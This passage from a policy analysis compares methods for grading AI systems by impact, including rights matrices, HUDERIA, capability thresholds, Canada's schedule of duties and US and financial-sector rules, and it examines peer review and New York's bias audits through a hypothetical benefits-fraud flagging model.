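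The method takes a moderate amount of work. Mantelero and colleagues report that people with the right background can finish a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. They designed the model themselves, though, and each of their case studies also had an expert review and a group discussion that an ordinary agency would have to arrange for itself. Mantelero told APDCAT that very few people are experts in this work so far. Free software for it has been available since October 2026. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes the software as a fixed set of forms. The software doesn't check the ratings, and APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

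An organisation that wants a low result can get one without lying. In another case study, a company assessed its own tool for ranking employees by their suitability for a vacancy. It rated the probability of discrimination as low because it had already checked the tool for bias, and the overall impact came out as low for every right on its list. The checks may well have been good, but a reader has to take the company's word for that. The rating should also help the company choose safeguards, but it already includes their benefit.

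### Judging in stages

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, relies more openly on judgement. In November 2024, its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method is optional guidance for countries that join the Council's treaty on AI, which requires measures against risk to be "graduated and differentiated".

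HUDERIA begins with a context-based risk analysis. The assessor looks for risk factors in the setting where people will use the system, in its design and development, and in its daily operation. For the flagging model, one factor in the setting is that claimants depend on the money. A factor in the design might be training data from past investigations, which show only the fraud that officers looked for. In daily operation, an officer with sixty files to review may follow the flag without checking it. The assessor then works out which rights these factors could affect and decides whether the system needs a full assessment, or whether the agency should be using AI for this at all. The assessment of the mail sorter would probably stop at this stage.

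A system that does go further has a consultation with the people affected and a detailed assessment, in which four variables calibrate the response:

- scale, or how grave the harm is
- scope, or how many people it reaches
- reversibility, or whether anyone can restore those people to their earlier position
- likelihood

The first three come from the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which companies were using before anyone applied them to AI.

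Suppose the agency is choosing between two versions of its model. One delays 400 valid claims a year by three weeks. The other delays only 20, but these are complicated cases that take a year to resolve, and some of the claimants lose their homes. The second version is better on scope, while the first is better on scale and reversibility. A scoring system would decide between them by adding up points. HUDERIA leaves the decision to the assessor, who has to explain why one pattern of harm needs stronger measures than the other. Most people would probably worry more about the 20, for reasons that an assessor can give in a written argument but not in a score.

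The Alan Turing Institute (2022), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, drafted an earlier version for the Council of Europe. It was closer to a scoring system, with a preliminary risk assessment and a "Risk Index Number". Mantelero criticises both this index and Canada's.

When people do the weighing, assessors can disagree and an agency can't know in advance which duties it will have, as with case-by-case proportionality. The early exit is also a weakness, because if the agency decides at the first stage that its model needs no full assessment, the model may never be reviewed again, much as a Canadian project self-assessed at Level I gets no peer review. Staged judgement is therefore much better suited to a regulator or large public body, with experienced staff and someone who reads their reasons, than to a small agency with one overworked lawyer.

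### Testing what a model can do

Lists, matrices and HUDERIA all start from how a system will be used. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know the uses, because customers will invent them. Developers or regulators can instead set the level by what the model can do. They define a dangerous capability, test for it, and require stronger safeguards once the model reaches a threshold.

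This approach depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Mougan and colleagues think a suitable test should resemble real conditions, detect small changes in ability, relate to the specific risk and follow good measurement practice. They compare three sets of tests for finding and exploiting security holes in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap to run and shows the model the vulnerable lines of code. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to be the most expensive. Each provides some information that the other two can't provide with less burden, so none is redundant. Because HonestCyberEval gives the model hints, passing it is only a weak sign of danger, and expensive safeguards should depend on passing a more realistic test.

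Several developers have written thresholds into their own policies. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind has a similar framework. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold related to weapons. Applying the stricter level when a result is unclear is the opposite of Canada's instruction to choose the lowest score for an unknown answer, and it is the better rule for severe harms.

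The weakness of these policies is that the company writes the thresholds, usually runs the tests and can revise the policy. A model also does better with good tools and many attempts, so a developer that tests half-heartedly will measure less capability than a determined criminal would find. Capability is also a poor guide to harm in a case like the benefits agency's, where a simple statistical model that would fail every one of these tests can still leave 400 people waiting for their rent money.

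### Choosing between them

| Method | Predictability | Sensitivity to context | Cost | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal list | High, as an organisation can look up its use before it builds anything | Low | Low for the organisation, but legislators have to keep the list up to date | Fairly hard, except through the description of the system's purpose |
| Rights matrix | Medium, since the grid is fixed but the ratings are not | High | A few meetings of people with scarce expertise | Fairly easy, because one adjective can change the result |
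| Staged judgement | Low | Very high | Low for harmless systems, high for the rest | Easy unless an outsider reads the reasons |
| Capability thresholds | Medium, since the threshold is known but the test result is not | Low for any particular use | High for realistic tests | Easy if the developer runs its own tests, harder if someone else does |

The methods that take most account of context rely most on the assessor's honesty. A rule-maker can partly get round this by combining methods, as the AI Act does when it puts a public benefits system on a list and then requires the agency to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. If the list sets a minimum level and the matrix can only raise it, an agency can't get below that level by writing "significant" where it means "serious", though the town with 50 claims a year has a few more duties than it needs. CIPL's proposal to let organisations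 argue their way off the list would spare the town those duties but give every agency a reason to understate the harm.

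## Deciding which duties rise with the level

An impact level protects people only if a rule attaches duties to it. Rule-makers usually do this in a schedule, a table with the duties down the side and the levels across the top. Whoever writes the schedule has to decide which duties apply to everyone and how steeply the others should rise with the level.

### Canada's schedule

Canada's schedule is Appendix C of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The table summarises the version that applied from April 2023 until June 2025, and the last column lists the changes the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed in November 2024. Gender-based Analysis Plus is the federal method for working out how a policy affects different groups, including those defined by age or disability.

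| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | As Level II | At least two experts | Same numbers |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Required | Required | Required | Same levels |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Also published documentation | As Level III | Notice at Level I too |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with each refusal | As Level II | As Level II | Same levels, more detail |
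| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | As Level III | Staff can override the system at Levels I and II |
| Training | None | Documentation | Also a course | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Training at every level |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board | Assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II |

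The 2023 version had an eighth row, on recovery plans for outages at the upper levels, which the proposal removed.

The Government of Canada says the amendment of 24 June 2025 makes systems more transparent, holds senior officials more accountable and improves testing and monitoring, which were also themes of the proposal. But the final text differs from the proposal. The duty to get legal advice was in clause 6.3.10 of both earlier documents, while the government's guidance, updated in May 2026, cites clause 6.3.12. The guidance confirms that requirements for the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still rise with the level. Departments can find the exact requirements in the current appendix on the Treasury Board's website.

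The proposal would have changed Level I, the bottom of the scale, the most. In the 2023 version, six of the eight rows were "None" at that level. In the proposal, only peer review and Gender-based Analysis Plus remain blank there.

The duties that each step up the scale adds are worth checking. When the benefits agency gained one mitigation point, its flagging model dropped from Level III to Level II. Under the proposal, the agency would still need a peer reviewer, a Gender-based Analysis Plus and individual explanations. It would no longer need the deputy head's approval, recurring technical training for its officers, a notice that points claimants to the published explanation, or a human to make the final decision. An officer already makes that decision, so the agency would probably benefit most from not needing the deputy head's approval.

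The step from Level III to Level IV is smaller. In the proposal, it adds a second expert and the Treasury Board's approval and leaves the other five rows unchanged. That seems too little for decisions that the proposal describes as likely to have irreversible and perpetual effects. The Treasury Board's approval may still be a large obstacle in practice, because ministers outside the department can refuse it.

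### The duties that never vary

Most of the directive is outside Appendix C and applies at all four levels. Before launch, a department must test its data and model for bias. It must monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule, check that the data are accurate and up to date, consult its lawyers from the concept stage, and tell clients how they can challenge a decision. It must also publish information on how well the system meets the programme's objectives. If the department uses proprietary software, the government keeps the right to inspect and test that software for an audit, an investigation or a court case.

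The Secretariat's proposal expanded several of these baseline duties. Departments would also test for accuracy. They would record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. Ways of challenging a decision would have to be timely, effective and easy to access. A senior official would approve a summary of how the system is fair and effective, and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The proposal also dropped one baseline duty, the release of custom source code that the government owns.

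The best reason to apply a duty at every level is that it could reveal that a system was assigned the wrong one. Suppose the agency put its mail sorter at Level I because a misrouted letter delays a claimant by a day. If the sorter misreads handwriting, and claimants whose disability affects their hands send the least legible letters, then those claimants face longer and more frequent delays. A bias test or a log of complaints would show this. If those duties began at Level II, the agency would have no way of learning that the mail sorter belonged at that level.

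Duties that use up scarce people, such as outside reviewers and deputy heads, are better candidates for grading.

A baseline duty can still vary in how much work it takes. For the mail sorter, a clerk could compare a week's errors for typed and handwritten letters. For the flagging model, a statistician would need false-positive rates for each type of disability, and for rare conditions it might take a year to collect enough cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes this approach to human oversight. It wants more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts a lighter approach elsewhere, but the organisation must always define the oversight clearly, document it and support it with training.

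### What can grow, and how to write it down

The crudest way to scale a duty is to require it only from a certain level up, as Canada does with Gender-based Analysis Plus. This is easy to check, but a great deal then depends on which side of the boundary a system falls. A more gradual way is to make the duty more demanding as the level rises. Canada requires a general explanation on a website at the low end and individual reasons for people who are refused at the high end.

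A schedule can also require more independent reviewers at higher levels, moving from a colleague on another team to another department to an outsider with no financial tie to the project. Canada mostly increases the number of reviewers instead. At Level IV, government reviewers must come from a short list of technical bodies, but the department can hire a contractor to do the review at any level that requires one.

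Frequency is easy to scale because it is already a number. The Government of Canada suggests that departments review their assessments more often at Levels III and IV, and also for systems that handle high volumes, affect many clients or operate in a fast-changing environment. The number of people affected, which the score leaves out, therefore has some influence, but only on a recommendation.

Requiring more senior approval as the impact level rises costs little money and can have a large effect, because an official who has to sign will want to know what could go wrong. It works only if the official can realistically refuse, which is hard for an assistant deputy minister whose own programme needs the system.

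Each cell of the schedule should state who must do what, by when, and what evidence they must keep. The 2023 directive required "adequate employee training", so a department could treat a slide deck as adequate. The 2024 proposal instead specified who must be trained, namely each employee who develops, uses or manages a system or makes decisions relating to it. For the flagging model, a usable cell would require every officer who reads flags to finish a half-day course before first use and repeat it each year, and the agency to keep the attendance list.

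The event that triggers a duty needs the same care. Canada requires an individual explanation when a decision denies a benefit or service or involves a regulatory action. The flagging model wrongly delays the claims of 400 people a year, most of whom eventually get their money. Their claims were not denied, so on a strict reading the agency does not owe them an explanation for the weeks they waited. A rule-maker with the benefits agency in mind would also require an explanation for delays longer than, say, ten days.

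Some duties should depend on a particular danger instead of the total score. A system that reaches Level III mainly because of its data gets the same duties as one that reaches it because of its effects on people, but having a human make the final decision does little to protect a badly secured database. The rule-maker could require extra security checks for any system that uses sensitive data, whatever its level, and require a human decision only for systems with serious effects on people. This would make the schedule longer, and fewer people would read all of it.

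Project teams also need to know when to carry out each duty. The Government of Canada's draft guide, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, sorts the duties by project stage, with legal advice during analysis and the choice of expert reviewer during design and building. The timing matters because faults that a reviewer finds a week before launch are unlikely to be fixed.

New duties need a transition period too. When Canada added requirements in April 2023, it gave new systems six months to comply and existing ones a year. A schedule with no set review date tends to stay unchanged until a scandal. Canada's directive requires a review of its text every two years, and the 2025 amendment came out of the fourth review.

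### One threshold instead of four levels

The US federal government uses a single threshold. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to important government services. Every high-impact use is subject to the same minimum practices:

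- testing before deployment
- an AI impact assessment
- ongoing monitoring
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight
- a way for affected people to appeal
- feedback from users and the public

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these in place. The memorandum replaced one from 2024, which had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety and required additional practices for the rights category.

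A single threshold is simple, and it gives everyone affected by a system above it a fairly complete set of protections. The flagging model would almost certainly qualify, because the flag is the reason the agency holds back the payment. But US agencies have more to gain than Canadian ones from describing a model favourably. A Canadian agency that gets its model from Level III down to Level II sheds about four duties, while a US agency that can argue its model is not a "principal basis" for the decision avoids every duty the threshold triggers. The memorandum also makes no formal distinction, among systems above the threshold, between those that could cause a three-week delay and those that could cause a wrongful arrest.

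An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system after concluding in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. The first ground is sensible because, for example, warning a suspect that a fraud model has flagged them could defeat the investigation. The second is riskier because an agency with a backlog can describe nearly any safeguard as an obstacle.

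In Canada, a department that wants an exception must submit a written rationale to a government-wide architecture review board. The assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must approve the rationale first, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Some institutions are entirely exempt from the directive, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefits to millions of families. A family that gets money from two federal bodies may therefore be protected by the directive when dealing with only one of them.

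### Letting the organisation write the schedule

Financial supervisors leave most decisions about risk ratings and the matching controls to the firms. Guideline E-23 from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, covers all their models, including AI. The final version, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Each institution must rate the risk of each model, using factors such as its purpose, complexity and effect on customers, and match the intensity of its controls to the rating. A bank might therefore have a separate team validate its mortgage model every year but check its meeting summariser only every three years.

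In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), opened a consultation on similar guidelines for AI risk management. Under the draft, a firm would assess each use of AI by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it, and apply controls in proportion. Firms would have a twelve-month transition period after MAS finalized the guidelines.

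This approach can fit duties to a system much more closely than a national table can, and it works better for models that nobody foresaw. But it depends on supervisors, who visit banks regularly, can demand to see the ratings and can punish a bank that rated its models too leniently. Few benefits agencies have a supervisor with comparable powers. A bank can also lose its own money when a model is wrong, whereas an agency may save money when a model wrongly withholds payments. An agency that wrote its own schedule would therefore need an outsider to approve it.

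### Can protection of rights come in degrees?

Many human rights groups object to any schedule of duties that rise with the level. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, argued in 2021 that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and others have raised the same concern. In their view, a person's right not to suffer discrimination is the same whether the system is at Level I or Level IV, so a state may not offer less protection because a system scored low on an assessment. Even a mail sorter that is harmless on average can fail an individual claimant completely.

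The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) wants the EU's fundamental rights impact assessments to aim mainly at preventing violations, using benchmarks drawn from human rights standards and assessors who know human rights. On this view, an agency that finds a likely violation must prevent it and may not instead rate the impact "moderate" and apply the duties for that level.

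Defenders of graduated schemes can reply that the schedule varies only the precautions and does not change anyone's rights. The mail sorter's Level I rating means that no outside expert reviews it before launch, but the agency still may not discriminate, and a claimant who loses out can still appeal. Canada's appendix makes this explicit for explanations, which are due "in addition to any applicable legal requirement". Some legal rights also already vary by degree, as *Baker* showed for procedural fairness.

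Baseline duties support this reply, provided that they work together. The 2023 directive gave everyone access to whatever recourse was available, but at Level I it did not require the department to tell people that a system had played a part in the decision. A claimant could appeal the result without thinking to ask whether software had misread the file. Moving notice to Level I, as the 2024 proposal did, makes the right to challenge a decision much more useful.

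The floor meets only part of the objection, because it has to be cheap enough to apply even to the mail sorter. Expensive precautions such as outside review are required only at the upper levels, so some violations will happen at the lower levels that a review would have prevented. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a state violates a right when it fails to take a precaution, or only when the harm occurs. If the failure is itself a violation, a low level can't excuse leaving out any precaution that would have worked. Few governments could afford all of those precautions for every mail sorter, but the argument is much stronger for the ones that cost little, such as notice.

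Tying protection to a level also creates a political risk, because a government can then reduce protection by moving a threshold or a date, without openly limiting any right. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* describes the EU's recent changes as deregulation under the guise of simplification, and says that the proposed amendments went far beyond small technical fixes. Whether or not that is fair to the whole package, it did postpone the duties for high-risk systems by more than a year. During that time, people who depend on disability benefits kept the same rights with fewer safeguards.

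### When the answer is not to use the system

Appendix C has no column for systems that a department should not use. A Level IV project needs the Treasury Board's approval, which the Board can withhold, but the schedule itself implies that enough duties make any system acceptable. Germany's Data Ethics Commission and the EU AI Act both put a ban at the top of their scales. Since bans cover only the uses that legislators have thought of, an agency also needs its own criteria for stopping a project.

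One reason an agency might seek a waiver is that it can't perform a required duty. For example, the schedule may require individual explanations when the supplier of the flagging model can't or won't disclose what led to a flag, or it may require a real human decision when each officer has four minutes per file. The agency should then change the product or the staffing, or abandon the project. A waiver would remove the safeguard where the agency has shown that it can't control the system.

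Another is that nobody can tell whether the system works. The flagging model may only have learned from past investigations whom officers used to suspect. More approvals would not solve that problem. The agency would first have to check a random sample of claims to find out where errors and fraud occur, and it might discover that the sample is enough without a model.

The duties can also cost more than the system is worth. In an invented example, the flagging model correctly flags 100 claims a year with overpayments of $3,000 each, which saves $300,000, and wrongly flags another 400. An officer spends four hours on each of the 500 checks at $60 an hour, which costs $120,000 and leaves an apparent gain of $180,000. If the Level III duties cost $150,000 a year, the gain falls to $30,000. The agency would be making 400 disabled people wait weeks for their money in return for $75 per person.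 Most officials would probably drop the project at that point, and one merit of the schedule is that they see the figure before launch.

Changing the design may be better than abandoning the model. If the agency paid flagged claims on time and checked them afterwards, a wrong flag would do the claimant very little harm. The agency would then have to recover money from the 100 people it had overpaid, which can also cause hardship, but for far fewer people. It should also compare the model with what officers do now. If officers pick claims to check on a hunch, and their hunches are wrong more often than the model's flags or fall harder on one group, refusing the model leaves claimants worse off.

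A department has to decide whether to use a system before paying for it, because afterwards it will find reasons to go ahead. In Virginia, state agencies complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before procurement or development. It has the heading "Should we deploy this AI?" and covers the business case, the law and the ethics. A second document deals with the supplier, and a third with how to carry out the commitments on testing, monitoring and oversight that the agency made in the first. Canada's first assessment happens at a similar stage, but it produces a level and a list of duties. A rule-maker could require the responsible official to state on that form what finding would lead the department to cancel the project.

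## Independent review and audit

The official who decides whether to launch a system usually hears about it from the people who built it, and an outside reviewer gives the official a second account. A review's value depends on who carries it out, what standards they use and how much of the system they can examine.

### Four kinds of scrutiny

| Kind | Who does it | Against what | With what access | Result |
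|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Colleagues outside the project team | The organisation's own rules | Potentially everything, if managers cooperate | Advice to management |
| Expert peer review | Outside specialists whom the organisation invites | A checklist and their own professional judgement | The documents they receive, and sometimes the model | A report with recommendations |
| Certification | A body with authority to issue certificates | A published standard or a law | Whatever the certification rules provide for | A certificate, usually with an expiry date |
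| Independent audit | Someone who neither built nor runs the system | Stated criteria | Whatever a law or contract provides for | An opinion on each criterion |

These kinds overlap. For example, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose an audit that ends with a certificate. They also count an outside contractor's work as internal if there are no robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. By that standard, if the benefits agency hires the supplier of its flagging model to review the model, the review is internal.

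Lam and colleagues want an audit to end in a definite result, such as a pass or a fail, so that other people can act on it. This works well if the criteria are good. For example, an auditor can establish that an agency never tested its model on claimants with rare conditions, although the rules required it. A peer reviewer has more freedom to point out that the rules overlook something. Peer review is therefore probably better for an unfamiliar kind of system, and an audit for a kind that has been reviewed many times.

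### Canada's peer review

The 2023 text of Canada's schedule requires no experts at Level I, at least one at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV. The June 2025 amendment seems to have left these numbers unchanged. When the Government of Canada released its guide to peer review in January 2025, the peer review duty was in clause 6.3.5 of the directive. The guide now gives the same numbers but cites clause 6.3.7, so the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has evidently updated it since its release.

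The department chooses its own reviewers. They can come from another public institution, a university, a non-governmental organisation such as a union or advocacy group, a contractor, or an advisory board that the Secretariat specifies. They normally need at least five years of relevant work experience and a security clearance. The Secretariat wants the review to cover technical and ethical questions. It strongly recommends more than one expert, even at Level II, because few people can judge both a model's tuning and its effect on disabled claimants.

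Reviewers have to disclose conflicts of interest, and the Secretariat treats payment for the review as a possible conflict. It allows payment but prefers a fair, documented fee that goes to the reviewer's institution. It also warns departments about reviewing each other's systems, since each would have a reason to review the other leniently.

The department then hands over the completed questionnaire and the evidence behind it. The evidence includes a description of the model and the points where people intervene, the origin of the data, the results of bias tests, the ways clients can challenge a decision, and the source code. If the department bought the system, it has to get the documents from the supplier. The Government of Canada can also authorise outsiders to use its right to inspect proprietary software.

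Reviewers should have access to the model itself "where possible", and they assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". So a reviewer could approve the flagging model after reading only the agency's account of its own tests.

The Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months for the review. It should come after the privacy assessment, when there is a real system to examine but still time to fix it. After confirming the impact level, reviewers examine data quality, fairness, privacy, security, model development, and whether staff are ready to use the system. Their report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones.

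At Levels II and III there is a single report, however many experts contribute, and each expert covers their own field. Level IV requires at least two independent reports. Having independent reports may matter more than the number of experts, because when a statistician and an ethicist divide one report between them, neither checks the other's work.

The department writes a response in which it commits to changes or explains why it rejects a recommendation. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme considers the report and the response before launch. The department must also publish the report before launch, or a plain-language summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure. The Secretariat encourages the department to publish its response too, but this is optional, so the public may see a criticism without learning what the department did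 about it.

Publishing the specifications in a journal, which the 2023 directive allowed as an alternative from Level II up, is a poor substitute. A journal's referees judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, and have little reason to ask whether the agency's officers will follow the flags too readily.

### Self-checks in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before the provider puts it on the market. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 43 lets providers in seven of the eight areas of Annex III do this check themselves. They verify their own quality management, compare their technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that their development process matches the documentation. They then sign a declaration of conformity.

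Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the only ones in Annex III whose providers may need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess conformity. These providers can assess their own systems if they fully apply the EU's harmonised technical standards. Those standards are overdue, and if they are still missing when the duties begin, biometric providers will need a notified body. The notified body gets access to the training and test data, and to the model itself if there is no other way to establish whether the system conforms. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves an outside body too.

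In the EU, the flagging model's supplier would check the model's compliance itself, because the model makes no decisions about faces. The agency would also write its own fundamental rights impact assessment and notify the supervising authority of the results, but it would not need the authority's approval. A model that an outside expert would review at Level II in Canada could therefore go into use in the EU without such a review.

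According to the Act's recitals, professional certifiers' experience is in product safety, so it is right to limit outside assessment of other systems at first. This is a fair reason for a delay. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, and public benefits would be a good place to start because claimants can't choose a more careful agency.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model legislation, proposed a stricter arrangement for public bodies in its *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used by Public Administration* (2022). The rules are binding only if a legislature adopts them. Under them, the authority still assesses its own system, but if the system is high-risk, independent experts review the assessment and the public can take part. This lets the people who know the system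 do the assessment while giving others a chance to point out its errors.

### What an auditor tests

Lam and colleagues published their 14 criteria for auditing hiring tools under a New York City law. Their firm, BABL AI, sells such audits, so it benefits from a broad view of what an audit should cover. Eight criteria concern disparate impact, meaning differences in a tool's results across groups. Three concern governance and three concern risk assessment. The last column of the table shows the criteria adapted to the benefits agency.

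| Criteria | What the auditee must show | Typical evidence | For the flagging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | It has defined the tool, the data, the groups and the outcome it measures, and calculated the differences | Reasons for measuring interviews instead of job offers, and a repeat of the calculation | A definition of a wrong flag, and error rates that the auditor sees staff recalculate |
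| Governance | Someone is accountable for the risk of bias and has carried out their duties | Policies, a committee's charter, interviews | Minutes of a meeting at which the responsible official changed the threshold |
| Risk assessment | It has identified the risks of bias and evaluated them properly | The assessment, and an interview with its writers | Notes of conversations with claimants whose payments were late |

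The auditor begins with a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works. The organisation then submits documents, and the auditor forms a first opinion on each criterion. The auditor checks whether the documents are accurate, for example by looking at official communication logs or watching staff redo a calculation. The organisation may correct factual errors in the draft report, but the auditor decides the opinion. The published report gives a result for each criterion and an overall outcome.

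An auditor can't tell from a written policy on overrides whether officers follow it. If the agency also produces a log of dated overrides with the officer's reason for each, the auditor can call a few of the officers and ask about the overrides they made.

The three groups of criteria are meant to inform each other. Lam and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that spreads candidates over several pages, where those on the first page get far more interviews. An auditor who calculates selection rates needs to know this. Similarly, if the agency's software lists flagged claims by score and officers rarely reach the bottom of the list, the claimants with the lowest suspicion scores may wait longest.

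Lam and colleagues prefer auditors to verify an organisation's own tests, partly because this is cheaper and partly because auditors who test a system themselves may be less able to judge that testing impartially. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. The case for some direct testing seems stronger for the flagging model, because an auditor who runs it on real claims can discover errors missing from the agency's documents. A second auditor can then check the first one's method.

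### New York's bias audits

The best evidence on compulsory audits of AI comes from New York City. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

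The audit has to report impact ratios by sex and race. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination, but the law itself sets no minimum.

A few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

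These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The main difficulty, though, is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can use the same software and disagree about whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how much weight either gives the output. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer should have had one. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

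Under such a law, the benefits agency could avoid the requirements by calling the flag one factor among many. Canada's directive prevents this because it also covers systems that only support a decision.

The published audits are also a selective sample. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Publishing a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, so a lawyer might reasonably advise that the fine for not publishing, at most $1,500 per violation per day, is the smaller risk.

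For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports covering 116 audits. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because one audit contains many ratios. The quality of the data is more worrying. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. A few audits used invented data, and one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those scores could not show how the tool treats real people.

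The enforcing department caught little of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

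The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of automated hiring tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. The results from 2023 to 2025 therefore reflect weak enforcement of the audit law, which might do more if it were better enforced.

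### Designing a review that works

Even with better enforcement, employers could still declare themselves exempt. A rule-maker can require them to register every tool they use for the relevant decisions and give reasons for any exemption, so that inspectors have a list to check. Gerchick and colleagues go further and would require organisations to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool. Registration also helps reduce selective publication if the auditor sends each report directly to the regulator, because the client then can't suppress a bad one.

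Payment is harder to deal with, because an auditor who upsets a client may lose the next contract. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully than auditors chosen and paid by the factories, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The method may work less well for AI, because a judgement about a model is harder to repeat than a smokestack reading. Still, a finance ministry could easily choose the benefits agency's auditor and charge the agency a set fee. Banning auditors from selling other services to the same client would also help.

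An honest auditor with good data can still miss the main harm if the audit's scope is too narrow. Local Law 144 requires figures on race and sex but not on disability or age. For tools that score candidates, it compares the share of each group scoring above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top 5%. An audit of the benefits agency on the same terms could find no problem even if the model wrongly flagged people with one type of disability far more often than others. In a graduated scheme, the impact assessment already lists the serious harms, so the rule-maker can require at least one audit criterion for each and let the auditor add criteria for any harms the assessment left out.

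Auditors also need access to the system. According to Gerchick and colleagues, New York's audits rarely state what access the auditor had, and the law lets employers pool data with others that use the same tool. An employer can therefore rely on an audit whose data includes few or none of its own applicants. The best time to secure access is before signing the supplier's contract, when the buyer can still go elsewhere. If the supplier wants to protect its code, it can let the auditor run tests through a remote connection without handing over the model's internal parameters. The audit report should state what the auditor asked for and did not get.

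Even a thorough report may not lead to any changes. Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, and a Canadian department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. A rule-maker could let the reviewer classify findings by severity, and could forbid launch until every major finding is resolved. This gives the reviewer a veto. Some reviewers will hesitate to use it and a few may use it too freely, so the department should be able to appeal to an official outside the programme. For lesser findings, it is probably enough to set a deadline and name a person responsible, as long as someone later checks that the problem was fixed.

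Outside scrutiny can also fail because reviewers don't know which systems exist. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its own agencies to say which AI tools they use. If an agency leaves a tool off its list, auditors can't schedule a review of it.

### Reviewing the flagging model at Levels II and IV

The flagging model is at Level II only because of the mitigation point for its feedback form, so the outside reviewer should check that form first. If officers have never heard of the form, the model loses the point and returns to Level III.

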